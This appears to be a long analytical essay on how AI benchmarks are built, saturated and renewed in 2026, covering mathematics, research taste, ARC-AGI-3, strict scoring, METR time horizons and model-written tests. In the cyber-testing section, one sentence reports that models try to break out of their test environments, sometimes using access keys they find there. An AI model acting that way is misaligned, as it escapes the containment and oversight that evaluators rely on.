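*FrontierMath Erdős* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that 17 of the 68 problems had solutions by 29 October. Many of the solutions came from OpenAI, which released more than 700 proofs that month. Bloom had estimated that AI had solved only three to five Erdős problems of this calibre before the benchmark began.

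The published proofs can now enter the training data of later models. Epoch AI plans to leave out any problem solved before a model's training cutoff and to compare all models on the rest. But if it leaves out all 17, every model tested by the end of October scores zero on the remaining 51, because any problem one of them solved is among the 17. If a newer model solves four of the 51, it has done something the older ones did not, but the comparison cannot show how much better it is. The solved problems are still of some use, because a later model that fails on them is probably weaker.

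An open problem is therefore a good test of the first models to solve it, but not of later ones. Benchmark builders can add new problems, but the supply is shrinking. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a December 2026 analysis by djbinder on LessWrong, found that 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics had been resolved in six months.

The wave also exposed a limit of verifiers, which suit problems that ask for a specific object, such as a matrix or a counterexample. Dan Romik, the third member of the board, pointed out that disproving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, would fit the format, but proving it would not. In September, Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) reported that an unreleased version of Claude had made a major advance related to the hypothesis. In November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a full proof found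 with Claude, and Lean's community certified it. Open Problems could not record that result, but a benchmark that accepts Lean proofs could have.

Romik also expected that, for at least a year, AI breakthroughs in mathematics would be short and mostly counterexamples or rare objects. The LessWrong analysis found that counterexamples made up only a fifth of AI results on the 300 most-discussed problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. Problems chosen because a program can check them therefore cover only a narrow part of what AI now does in mathematics.

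### Measuring research taste by results

Much of research consists of decisions that no program can mark right or wrong. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) defines research taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results. It tests the last two by letting a model direct a small research project and measuring how well the project turns out.

The benchmark has eight AI research tasks, such as choosing training data and defending a model against hostile prompts. The tested model describes an experiment in words, and a fixed coding agent, powered by Claude Opus 4.8, implements it and reports back. The tested model then plans the next experiment, and the cycle repeats until it has used 40 hours on a single H100, an AI processor. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, at least two per task, to direct the same coding agent under the same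 limits.

Experts provide the standard of comparison, but a program scores each project's final product, using data that the person or model in charge never saw. If a model needs 20 hours of computing to match what the best expert on a task reached in 40, its multiplier on that task is 2. Opus 5.5 averaged a multiplier of 2.3 across tasks, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. It probably does better than the best of a few experts per task, though perhaps only slightly.

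The rate of progress depends heavily on the measure. The best models' multiplier has doubled about every 3 months since December 2025, but the quality of their final results relative to the experts' has doubled only every 14.6 months since 2023. Newer models reach a good result much sooner, while their final results have improved far more slowly.

Unlike an exam, the tasks leave a lot of room for scores above the human level. The multiplier doesn't measure how far a model exceeds the expert's best score, so Jaffe and Sherburn compare the newest models directly with Claude Opus 5.0 and convert the result into human units.

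TasteVal's tasks are better defined than most research because each has a fast, reliable score to aim for. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule on four tasks, the multipliers of the two models they tried fell by about half, though four tasks are too few to measure the drop precisely. None of the 540 model submissions they classified contained a component new to the literature, but neither did any of the experts'. TasteVal's larger omission is that neither the models nor the experts had to choose the problem.

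### Measuring research taste by experts' opinions

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can judge a project before anyone has carried it out. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for AI safety research. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart with strong confidence. They also limited how often any proposal could appear, which left 92 pairs.

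They filtered so heavily because the raw opinions were close to noise. Before the discussions, researchers agreed with their colleagues 53% of the time, when chance would be 50%. On the final 92 pairs, estimated agreement was 77%. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the labels 60% of the time, and the other 18 models' scores were statistically indistinguishable from chance. In a rerun that Sarah Wang published in November 2026, two newer models scored near chance and a third, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below it.

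Even the 60% is weak evidence that Fable 5 has this skill. A model that guessed on 92 pairs would score at least 60% about 3% of the time, so if 19 models guessed independently, at least one would score that high roughly 4 times in 10. But pure luck is a less likely explanation because Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when allowed to reason for longer, and by the same amount when it scored proposals one at a time.

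In an online discussion of *TASTE*, a reader objected that the researchers had talked to each other before settling on their labels, while the models had not. A co-author conceded that a fairer conclusion might be that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have talked first. Another reader calculated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes per proposal, which suggests that neither the researchers nor the models did as well as they could have.

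### What disagreement with experts proves

If models are now better judges than the experts, a low score on such a test could in principle mean that the experts are wrong. To estimate how often they are wrong, suppose every pair has a truly better proposal, each researcher picks it with probability a, and their errors are independent. Two researchers then agree with probability a² + (1 − a)². Agreement of 77% implies that a is about 0.87, so a perfect judge would match the labels 87% of the time. Any judge better than the researchers would score between 77% and 87%, and a judge that scored 60% would be right only about 64% of the time.

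A judge who is better than the experts can score low only if the experts share the same mistakes, for example because they all overrate a fashionable method. For a perfect judge to score 60%, the labels would have to be wrong on 40% of the pairs. That could happen in a young field with little feedback. But for each of these pairs a researcher was strongly confident and other researchers mostly agreed, so the claim that a low score reflects better judgement would need separate evidence.

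The evidence so far suggests that the models are simply weaker judges. Some of them changed their stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points when Baig and colleagues swapped the order of the two proposals, and a good judge would not do that. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to focus on this. And a model that understood the field better than these researchers should often be able to predict their preferences, even when it disagreed with them.

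Other studies have mixed results. For *InsightPro* (2026), three experts scored 72 research ideas in 12 fields. GPT-6 Astra's scores correlated with theirs at 0.59, about the same as the experts' scores correlated with each other (0.57). The ideas came from six AI systems, so differences in quality may have been easier to spot than in *TASTE*. *IdeaTaste* (2026) found that reviewers gave the lowest chances of success to AI proposals that had no counterpart in published human research, and concluded that the models' taste is weaker, not just different. But the reviewers were only predicting success. In one example, they rated a published human paper below two AI proposals and guessed that AI had written the paper.

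Carrying out the rival proposals would settle some of these disputes. Baig and colleagues analysed the researchers' discussions and attributed 23% of the disagreements to different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalise, many of which an experiment could test. Another 21% came from giving different weight to importance, novelty and practicality, and no experiment can show which weighting is right. As models improve, tests based on opinions will become harder to interpret, but those based on results will still work for questions that results can answer.

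### Experts as judges of finished work

In Epoch AI's podcast on whether benchmarks are doomed, Greg Burnham suggests having people judge AI systems' finished work. He cites the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, where Google submitted its AI's proofs anonymously. Two judges marked each proof with a detailed rubric, as they did for the students. Burnham thinks AI systems could enter short-story competitions or submit papers for peer review in the same way. These processes already exist for human work, so nobody has to design a new test, but the results arrive more slowly than automatic scores.

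Tom Adamczewski also sees a role for human judges, now that some tests consist of a single large piece of work. He would like researchers to find out how to use language models well as graders, while Burnham is less sure that a model's vague, qualitative judgements can be trusted. *TASTE* supports Burnham's caution for research proposals, though *InsightPro* suggests that the best models may be adequate for coarser comparisons.

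They differ more on what a high score means. Adamczewski says that if someone had told him in 2020 that AI would solve questions like those in GPQA, he would have predicted much larger economic effects than followed when models got half of them right. He suspects that something about long, messy work is inherently hard to turn into a test. Burnham replies that people should read benchmarks literally, so passing GPQA shows only that a model can answer self-contained science questions at graduate level. He calls the present "a golden age of benchmarking" because testing capable models reveals more, even if tests answer a shrinking share of what people want to know.

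Burnham's reading is the safer one, but it leaves a developer or government to guess how far a result extends to the work they care about. Testing AI on real work reduces that guesswork, as long as the judges can tell good work from bad. For the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of freelance jobs, human graders decide whether a client would accept the AI's product. Burnham says this was easy at the time of the podcast because the failures were obvious. He gives the example of a model that produced an unrecognisable blob when asked to draw the Superman logo. He expects finer judgements to be harder, so human grading will need more time and skill as the AI's work improves.

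## Tests that are renewed, by people or by AI

Writing a new exam from scratch takes months, so many developers keep a test's idea and replace its questions, format or scoring. Some of these changes prevent contamination, others give scores room to rise again, and all make old and new scores harder to compare.

### Questions newer than the model

A model cannot have memorised a question that did not exist when its training ended. LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark from 2024, collects problems from contest websites and records the date of each one, so a tester can use only problems that appeared after a model's training data ends. The dates also help to expose contamination. If a model solves 60% of the older problems and 35% of the newer ones, while other models do as well on the newer problems as on the older ones, it was probably trained on many of the older ones.

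Forecasting questions offer even better protection, because the answers can't leak before anyone knows them. ForecastBench, another benchmark from 2024, uses a regularly updated set of 1,000 questions about future events. But a question about the next six months takes six months to score, and by then the model may have a successor.

Newer questions are not necessarily harder. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists LiveCodeBench and the 2025 AIME, a school mathematics contest with new problems every year, among its retired tests. LiveBench, which also replaces its questions regularly, had a very high saturation index in the study by Akhtar and colleagues. Contest organisers write for human contestants, whose level changes little from year to year, so a model that has mastered last year's contest will probably do well on this year's. Forecasting leaves more room for improvement,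 though some events are unpredictable and nobody knows the highest achievable score.

### Questions written by a program

A program can produce new questions without waiting for events. For *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh and colleagues turned 100 grade-school word problems into templates with blanks for the names and numbers. A program filled in the blanks and calculated the answers, producing 50 versions of each problem. The supply of versions is practically unlimited, and their answers are correct as long as the template is, but an error in a template affects every version made from it.

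Some generators can also raise the difficulty. Suppose a program writes puzzles in which a ball moves between cups, and a model follows each move correctly 99% of the time. The model solves about half of the puzzles with 70 moves. A model that makes half as many mistakes per move solves 70% of them, but the tester can bring its score back to about half by generating puzzles with 138 moves.

Making the puzzles longer restores headroom and takes almost no effort, but it only tests a narrow skill. A model that can follow the ball through 138 moves may be no better at anything else. If the tester lets the model run code, the model can write a short program to track the ball, and longer puzzles are then no harder.

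### A harder format: the ARC-AGI series

ARC-AGI is a series of puzzle tests devised by the researcher François Chollet. In the first two editions, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. The second edition is now close to saturated. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score on it in the ARC Prize competition rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026.

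The third edition, from March 2026, replaced the grids with 135 small interactive games without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* lists four abilities that the games test: exploring, building a model of how the game works, finding out the goal, and planning how to reach it. The score also depends on how few actions the player needs compared with people.

The builders describe the games as 100% solvable by humans, but a typical person may not solve all of them. According to a passage that brianpeiris posted on an online forum, ten people tried each game, and the builders considered only games that at least two people had completed at first sight.

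The change of format brought scores back down to nearly zero, but only briefly. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports early scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, scored 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% with an adapter for its developer's own software, according to EconoTimes (2026).

OpenAI had found a similar effect in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) attributes the gain to keeping the model's earlier reasoning available and condensing it when it grows too long. The standard score is reasonable for comparing models under equal conditions, but the 99.9% score is the relevant one for an upper bound on what GPT-6 Astra can do. By that measure, the third edition lasted about six months.

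### The same abilities under stricter scoring

Test builders can also keep the tasks easy and require a model to get them right every time. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) did this in *Humanity's First Exam*, a benchmark from Google. They collected social-media posts about silly mistakes by frontier models, grouped the mistakes under 23 skills, such as counting objects or following an arrow, and wrote new questions for each skill. They kept a question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. Then they wrote four close variants of each question, changing details such as names or the picture, and kept only the variants that some model also failed.

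This produced 315 families of five questions, each of which takes a person about a minute. Four people answered the original question in each family without a calculator or other tools. The researchers dropped 64 families because fewer than three of the four people were right. They then dropped another 115, nearly half of those left, after a review found ambiguous questions, wrong answers or other faults. After removing one variant from each remaining family, they had 136 families of four, or 544 questions. They keep 432 of these private.

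Each model answers every question six times. Ordinary accuracy is the share of correct answers. The strict score is the probability that four answers to each of the four questions in a family, drawn at random from the six, are all correct. For a question with c correct answers out of six, and for a family of four questions, the formulas are:

- probability that four drawn answers are all correct: p = C(c, 4)/C(6, 4), where C(c, 4) is the number of ways to choose 4 items from c
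- strict score of the family: p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄

Suppose a model answers each of the four questions six times and makes one mistake. Its accuracy is 23 out of 24, or 96%. There are 15 ways to choose four of the six answers to the question it missed, and only 5 of them leave out the mistake, so its strict score on that family is 33%.

The top five models scored between 96% and 98% on ordinary accuracy and between 80.5% and 92.4% on the strict score, where they averaged 86%. The wider spread makes them easier to tell apart. GPT-6.2 Astra led Gemini 4 Carbon, the fifth model, by 2.2 points on accuracy and 11.9 points on the strict score. The margin of error also grew, so the improvement is smaller than the gap in points suggests. If the two models' errors are independent, the lead rises from about 1.9 to 3.0 standard errors, which still makes a doubtful difference fairly clear.

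Strict scoring restored less headroom at the top. GPT-6.2 Astra's strict score was already 92.4% when the benchmark came out. On an individual question, it gave four correct answers out of four 97.5% of the time, barely less than its accuracy of 97.8%, so nearly all its mistakes are on about 11 questions that it gets wrong almost every time. Requiring more repeats would hardly lower its score, though adding more variants might.

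A few faulty questions among those 11 would matter a lot. Kelly and colleagues had the wrong answers from all 18 models checked by another model, which flagged only 3% of them as possibly defensible. The share could be higher for questions the best model consistently fails, as it was in the physics benchmarks.

The 86% is also weak evidence of how often models fail at easy tasks in general, because the researchers selected questions that a model had answered wrongly. It also doesn't show that models are less reliable than people, because nobody has measured people with the strict score. On the original questions that stayed in the benchmark, people were right 90.8% of the time, even though the researchers had removed the ones people found hardest. Models and people do fail at different things. Misreading images caused 73% of the models' wrong answers, while people found reading images easiest.

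Measuring a model's consistency on easy tasks does little to help a developer rule out a dangerous ability. A model that sometimes miscounts coffee mugs might still find a flaw in a bank's software, and it might need to succeed only once.

In one family of four spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. That variant drew 78 wrong answers out of a possible 108, while the other three drew 11 in total. People had checked that all four followed the same logic. If versions of a question can differ this much in difficulty after a careful review, a new batch of program-generated questions can easily be unintentionally harder or easier than the old one.

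### Comparing scores across editions

Suppose a model scores 80% on last year's edition of a test and a newer model scores 60% on this year's. The newer model may be worse, or the new edition may be harder. To tell which, the test's builders can keep some of the old questions in the new edition as anchor items. If the older model solved 70% of 200 anchor items and the newer one solves 82%, the newer model is very likely better, despite its lower overall score. Item response theory, a statistical method for estimating question difficulty and model ability on one scale, can use these shared questions to convert scores from one edition to the other.

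Anchor items, the questions that link one edition of a test to the next, have to be old, so models are more likely to have seen them in training. They also have to be hard enough that the best models still miss some. Test builders therefore have good reasons to remove them.

Another solution is to run the older models on the new edition, but this costs money, and developers eventually withdraw old models. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash was one of the models used to build Humanity's First Exam, but before the final evaluation Google had begun redirecting requests for it to a newer model, so Kelly and colleagues had to leave it out of their main results.

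The Intelligence Index shows how quickly these problems add up. The company Artificial Analysis produces this score by combining several benchmarks. It launched version 4 in January 2026, then held back changes to keep the index stable during major model launches. On 4 September it announced version 4.2, which dropped GPQA Diamond as saturated and added two tests of office work. Three days later, version 4.3 replaced another test and upgraded one, according to Artificial Analysis' *AI Model & API Providers Analysis*.

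Version 5 of the index came out on 27 October. Artificial Analysis (2026) added two benchmarks, revised or replaced three and removed three. The four unchanged benchmarks, out of nine, make up 35% of the new index. The company also increased the share of tests with private questions or answers to 60%.

In version 4.3, the best open-weight model, meaning one that anyone can download, was 3 points behind the leader. In version 5 it was 12 points behind. The leader was Claude Opus 5.5 with 58 points, and the open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro with 46, although its developer had not yet released the weights. If the index is a simple weighted average, four of the new or revised parts account for nearly the whole gap:

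| Part of version 5 | Weight | Claude Opus 5.5 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Contribution to the gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science (new) | 15% | 59% | 34% | 3.8 |
| HLE-Diamond (replacement) | 10% | 68% | 37% | 3.1 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 (new) | 15% | 46% | at most 28% | at least 2.7 |
| CritPt v2, hard subset (revised) | 10% | 61% | 45% | 1.6 |

The gap therefore widened mostly because the test changed, so it isn't evidence that open-weight models lost ground in those weeks. Part of the increase comes from removing easy questions. For the hard subset of CritPt, the physics benchmark, Artificial Analysis left out 30 of 70 questions because seven frontier models had solved them in every attempt. GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Opus 5.5 by 11 points on the remaining 40. If both models solve all of the other 30, the lead on the full set is about 6 points.

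The gap between a model's scores at its lowest and highest effort settings also grew between versions 4.3 and 5, from 20 points to 29 for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and from 10 to 20 for GPT-6.1 Sol. Version 5 may therefore spread scores further apart in general, but that probably isn't the whole explanation, because the open-weight gap quadrupled. The total scores alone don't show whether the new index tests skills that open-weight models lack, or whether those models do worse on its private questions because their developers trained them towards the public ones.

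Artificial Analysis handled the change better for one part, its test of knowledge and made-up answers. It compared models' scores on the old and new versions and found they averaged 2 points lower on the new one, so readers know roughly how far the scale moved. The company also launched a separate Progress Index that tracks capability over time on one continuous scale. This is sensible, because the index used to compare current models can then change as often as needed.

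### The new cyber tests of 2026

Tests of hacking skills changed format in mid-2026. Axios describes the older tests as isolated tasks, such as a staged puzzle with a predictable solution or a search for flaws that had already been fixed. In late June, Irregular, a testing lab that works with OpenAI, Anthropic and governments, released a benchmark of the operations that make up an attack, such as gaining extra privileges on a system or reaching a restricted network. The security company Wiz and the testing company Vals AI were developing similar tests.

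David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, told Axios that the company's agents had surpassed every public cyber benchmark within four weeks, with the help of extra training and human expertise. Armadin sells security testing, so he has an interest in calling public benchmarks "useless", but the new tests suggest that others saw the same problem. He wants future tests to cover longer attacks in environments that resemble real company systems, and to measure how much effort or money an attack takes. That measure would be useful because it can still distinguish models that all succeed.

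More realistic tests are harder to run safely. Slater reported that models try to break out of their test environments, sometimes using access keys they find there. Contamination also remains a problem, since published flaws end up in training data and undisclosed flaws are expensive to obtain.

### AI as test builder

All these renewals need people to think of tasks and check them. Nathan Lambert (2026) argues in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma* that the field knows much more clearly how to raise scores than how to create meaningful benchmarks at the frontier. If models could build tests themselves, the progress that makes existing tests too easy would also help to replace them.

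An automated process typically has three stages. One model writes a question, an answer and sometimes a program to grade responses. Another model solves the question without seeing the answer, and the builders discard or review the question if the two answers differ. Finally, the builders run several models on the remaining questions and remove those that every model solves and those that look broken because no model solves them.

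AI models can write test questions well when the material is simple. Perez and colleagues had models write 154 sets of test questions for *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), and human reviewers agreed with 90% to 100% of the answer labels. *YourBench* (2025) generated questions from documents to imitate seven parts of MMLU. The whole exercise cost less than $15, and the new questions ranked models in the same order as the original ones. But neither result shows that a model can write questions that are hard for the best current models.

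Models have also become useful for checking tests. Epoch AI's AI-assisted review of FrontierMath found fatal errors that mathematicians had missed. People wrote those problems, so the model could compare its answers with independent ones. When models both write and check the problems, they may make the same mistakes in both steps.

Suppose a model writes 1,000 questions with an answer key, and 100 of its answers are wrong. A second model answers the same questions and also makes 100 mistakes. Of these, 60 match the first model's wrong answers, and the other 40 are on questions the first model answered correctly. Discarding every question on which the two models disagree leaves 860 questions with correct answers and 60 with wrong ones. A perfect model would score 93% on this test, while the model that wrote it would score 100%. The process also removes the 40 sound questions that the second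 model got wrong, which are the kind a harder test needs.

Using models from different companies helps only if they have different weaknesses. In Humanity's First Exam, models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic often failed the same variant of a question. In families of variants that at least three models failed, the variant with the most failures accounted for 61% of them on average, compared with 43% if each model's failures had fallen on a random variant. Two models from different companies also mostly agreed when they sorted the wrong answers by cause, but Kelly and colleagues point out that no human annotators checked those labels.

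Builders can avoid some of these errors by choosing tasks that are easier to create than to solve. For example, a model can multiply two large prime numbers to create a factoring problem, or plant a bug in a working program for another model to find. The answer is known in advance, even if the task is too hard for the builder to solve. Building tests of this kind is likely to get faster as models improve.

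Models have been less successful at designing evaluations of research skill, which takes judgement. In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), models designed new evaluations and METR's researchers scored them. METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review.

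METR nevertheless rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Both findings can be true if METR's bar is lower than what its staff would actually use. The improvement is substantial, but an expert still has to find the faults in a borderline design and decide whether it measures anything important.

That review limits how much time AI can save. If writing a test takes four months and checking it takes two, a model that writes four times as fast cuts the total from six months to three. Checking would still take two months even if writing were instant, and could take longer if AI writes many more questions. Models may soon do most of the writing and checking for tests whose answers a program can check. Tests of judgement will depend on experts' time as long as the models that build them are no better at judging research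 than the models they test.

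## Measuring models by how long the work takes people

A benchmark's old scores lose much of their meaning when its builders replace the questions. METR's time horizon avoids part of this problem by expressing a model's ability in hours of human work, a unit that stays the same when the tasks change. Unlike a percentage score, a time horizon also has no fixed maximum, so it can keep rising as long as someone supplies longer tasks and measures how long people take to do them.

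Kwa and colleagues introduced the measure in March 2025. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) note in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that The New York Times has since compared METR's chart of time horizons to Moore's law, the long-running doubling of transistors on a chip. People use the chart to see how long a task the best model can do and how fast that length is growing. Errors in the data affect these two figures very differently.

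### From test runs to hours

METR times skilled people on each task and runs agents on the same tasks. For each model, it then fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the time people need. If h is the model's time horizon and t is the human time for a task, the curve is:

- chance of success: p = 1/(1 + e^(−x))
- where x = β × (log₂ h − log₂ t)

This is a logistic curve. When t equals h, x is zero and the chance of success is 50%. The number β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

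Suppose a model succeeds in 80% of its runs on tasks that take people 30 minutes, and in 20% of its runs on tasks that take them 8 hours. Its odds of success are 4 to 1 on the short tasks and 1 to 4 on the long ones, so x, the natural logarithm of the odds, falls from 1.39 to −1.39. The long tasks take 16 times as long, which is four doublings, so β is 2.77/4, or 0.69. On a logarithmic scale, the point halfway between 30 minutes and 8 hours is 2 hours, so the model's 50% time horizon is 2 hours. Its 80% time horizon is 30 minutes.

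With this value of β, the odds of success are simply h divided by t, which makes the rest of the curve easy to calculate:

| Human time for the task | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 1.2 minutes | 99% |
| 30 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 67% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 4 hours | 33% |
| 8 hours | 20% |
| 16 hours | 11% |

METR fits its real curves to all the tasks at once and gives less weight to tasks from large families of similar tasks. It publishes the 50% and 80% horizons but not the 99% horizon, which would matter more to someone deciding whether to leave a model unsupervised. In the example, the 99% horizon is just over a minute. METR explains that measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, all very short, and that a few broken ones could distort the result.

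The logistic curve is a convenient description, but it doesn't explain how agents fail. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) tried both a logistic and an exponential curve on a set of mathematical programming problems. On the exponential curve, the chance of success shrinks by the same proportion with every extra minute the task takes people. The two curves ranked models similarly and gave horizons of the same order of magnitude, but they differ more on long tasks. A model with a 2-hour horizon has a 20% chance of success on 8-hour tasks under the logistic curve, as in the table above, but only a 6% chance under the exponential curve.

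The second curve would be right for a single kind of task if agents were equally likely to fail at every stage. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) found no sign in METR's published runs that agents become less likely to fail as they get further into a task, although the analysis depends on an assumption about how longer tasks relate to shorter ones.

### What a two-hour horizon means

A model's time horizon measures how difficult a task it can manage, based on how long the task takes people. A model with a 2-hour horizon does not necessarily work for two hours, because agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

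A model with a 2-hour time horizon can succeed consistently on some 2-hour tasks and fail consistently on others, rather than having an even chance on each. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon on the original tasks was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across METR's data. Models got the same result in every run on 83% of tasks, compared with the roughly 60% expected if only a task's human time mattered and runs were independent. Running one task six times therefore reveals much less about a model than running six different tasks.

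The human in the comparison is someone new to the project. METR gives people the same instructions as the agents, so its 2-hour tasks are comparable to what a new hire or freelance contractor could do in 2 hours. An employee who already knows the code might need much less time.

Most of the tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score them. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, but it expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. In some fields, the time a task takes people is a poor guide to how hard it is for models. Nguyen and Fithian note that METR found only a weak relationship between the two when it tested models on understanding videos.

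A long task must also be one connected piece of work. METR counts 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because 1,000 people could each solve one. Debugging a complicated system is different, since each repair can reveal a problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

### Running out of long tasks

The original collection of March 2025 had 170 tasks, and the best models' horizon on them had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Most of the tasks behind that figure took people 8 hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), so they were bound to become too easy to measure the limits of better models.

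In January 2026, METR added 73 tasks and removed 15, for a total of 228. The number that take people 8 hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR then estimated the horizons of 14 models again, including these:

| Model | Horizon on old tasks, minutes (interval) | Horizon on new tasks, minutes (interval) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, first version | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) |
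| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |

GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, although the model had not changed. Measuring tasks by human time therefore makes scores from two task collections only roughly comparable, because tasks that take people equally long may not be equally hard for a model. On the old tasks, METR's new testing software also raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon from 122 minutes to 164 and lowered GPT-4o's from 9.2 minutes to 6.0. These changes are all within the margins of error.

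Growth looked faster because estimates for older models fell and those for newer models rose. The doubling time dropped from 165 days to 131 for models released since 2023, and from 109 days to 89 for those released since 2024. METR thinks the added tasks probably had a slightly different spread of difficulty, so this change isn't evidence that progress sped up.

The added long tasks made the estimates for strong models more precise. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the interval fell from 4.4 times the estimate on the old tasks to 2.3 times on the new ones. But about three weeks later, in February, METR added Claude Opus 4.6 to the chart, and its estimate was much less precise. Its estimated horizon was about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. If horizons double every 131 days, that interval covers nearly 16 months of progress.

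Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR, wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that she did not take the 12-hour figure literally. The collection had 19 software tasks estimated to take people more than 8 hours. Cotra reports that Opus 4.6 solved four of them reliably and another ten some of the time, and failed every attempt on the other five.

### Why the interval widens

To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, testers need many tasks close to that length. Two hypothetical models with horizons of 12 and 24 hours, and the same steepness as before, would succeed on 92% and 96% of 1-hour tasks, so even a large set of those tasks would barely separate them. On 16-hour tasks, they would succeed 43% and 60% of the time. Testers learn far more from each 16-hour task, but METR has few of them.

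METR calculates its intervals by drawing a new collection at random from its existing tasks, with some tasks appearing more than once and others not at all. It fits the curve to the new collection and repeats the process many times. If a model fails 50 of 228 tasks, a redrawn collection will usually contain between 44 and 56 failures, and the curve will hardly move. If the model fails only 5, a redrawn collection will usually contain between 3 and 7 failures, but about one in eight will contain two or fewer. In those collections the model seems able to do almost every task, and the fitted curve may not fall to 50% until far beyond the length of the longest task.

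This affects the upper end of the interval most. For Opus 4.6, the upper end is 5.5 times the estimate, while the lower end is a little under half of it. If a model solved every task, any sufficiently long horizon would fit its results, so the interval would have no upper end.

Small choices in the analysis also matter more when there are so few failures. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in regularisation, a penalty that keeps a fitted curve from following the data too closely. The correction lowered the estimated time horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier ones, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026).

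On 8 May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and noted that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. Mythos Preview was still the last model on the chart when Nguyen and Fithian analysed it in October.

### The November 2026 update

Kinniment and colleagues published METR's next update on 20 November. It adds tasks estimated to take people much longer, as well as more open-ended ones. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, which relays a report by The Information, Faisal (2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon has been doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

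A doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days. In January, METR estimated 131 days for models released since 2023, with an interval from 107 to 161. The new rate falls within that interval, so it is not clear evidence of acceleration. News reports that compare it with an earlier doubling time of four months are using the January estimate, not METR's original figure of seven months.

The new level also fits the earlier trend. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 5.3 hours in late 2025. GPT-6 Astra's horizon of one work week, taken as 40 hours, is 2.9 doublings longer. OpenAI released it in September 2026, about nine and a half months after Opus 4.5, so the horizon doubled about every 3.3 months. This is only a rough check because the two estimates come from different sets of tasks.

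Cotra's forecasts show how quickly this growth exceeded informed expectations. In January 2026 she predicted that the best horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with an 80% chance that it would be no more than about 40 hours. By March she considered this much too conservative. GPT-6 Astra seems to have reached the 40-hour mark more than three months before the end of the year.

If the trend continued, a horizon of one work week in September 2026 would grow to a working month (about 160 hours) in spring 2027 and a working year (2,000 hours) about a year later. METR could confirm this only with tasks of roughly those lengths. Even the 32-hour tasks that a METR staff member costed earlier in 2026 are shorter than GPT-6 Astra's estimated horizon. Because having people work on a test task for a month is so expensive, METR will probably have to rely even more on estimated human times.

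Models did less well in the update when the work called for judgement. In one trial, they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America, which relays MIT Technology Review. The article suggests this is because reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, is harder to apply when success is vague or slow to confirm. The method has driven much of the progress in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the result. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who also worked on the open-world evaluations, welcomed the more creative tasks and was not surprised that models fell short on them.

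A week-long horizon therefore applies to a week of work with a clear goal and a result that someone can check. It is weaker evidence about a researcher's normal week, which includes deciding what to work on and noticing when an approach no longer makes sense. Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that horizons extrapolated from METR's chart are more than 30 times longer than those OpenAI and Google found in their own work.

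### How accurate are the human times?

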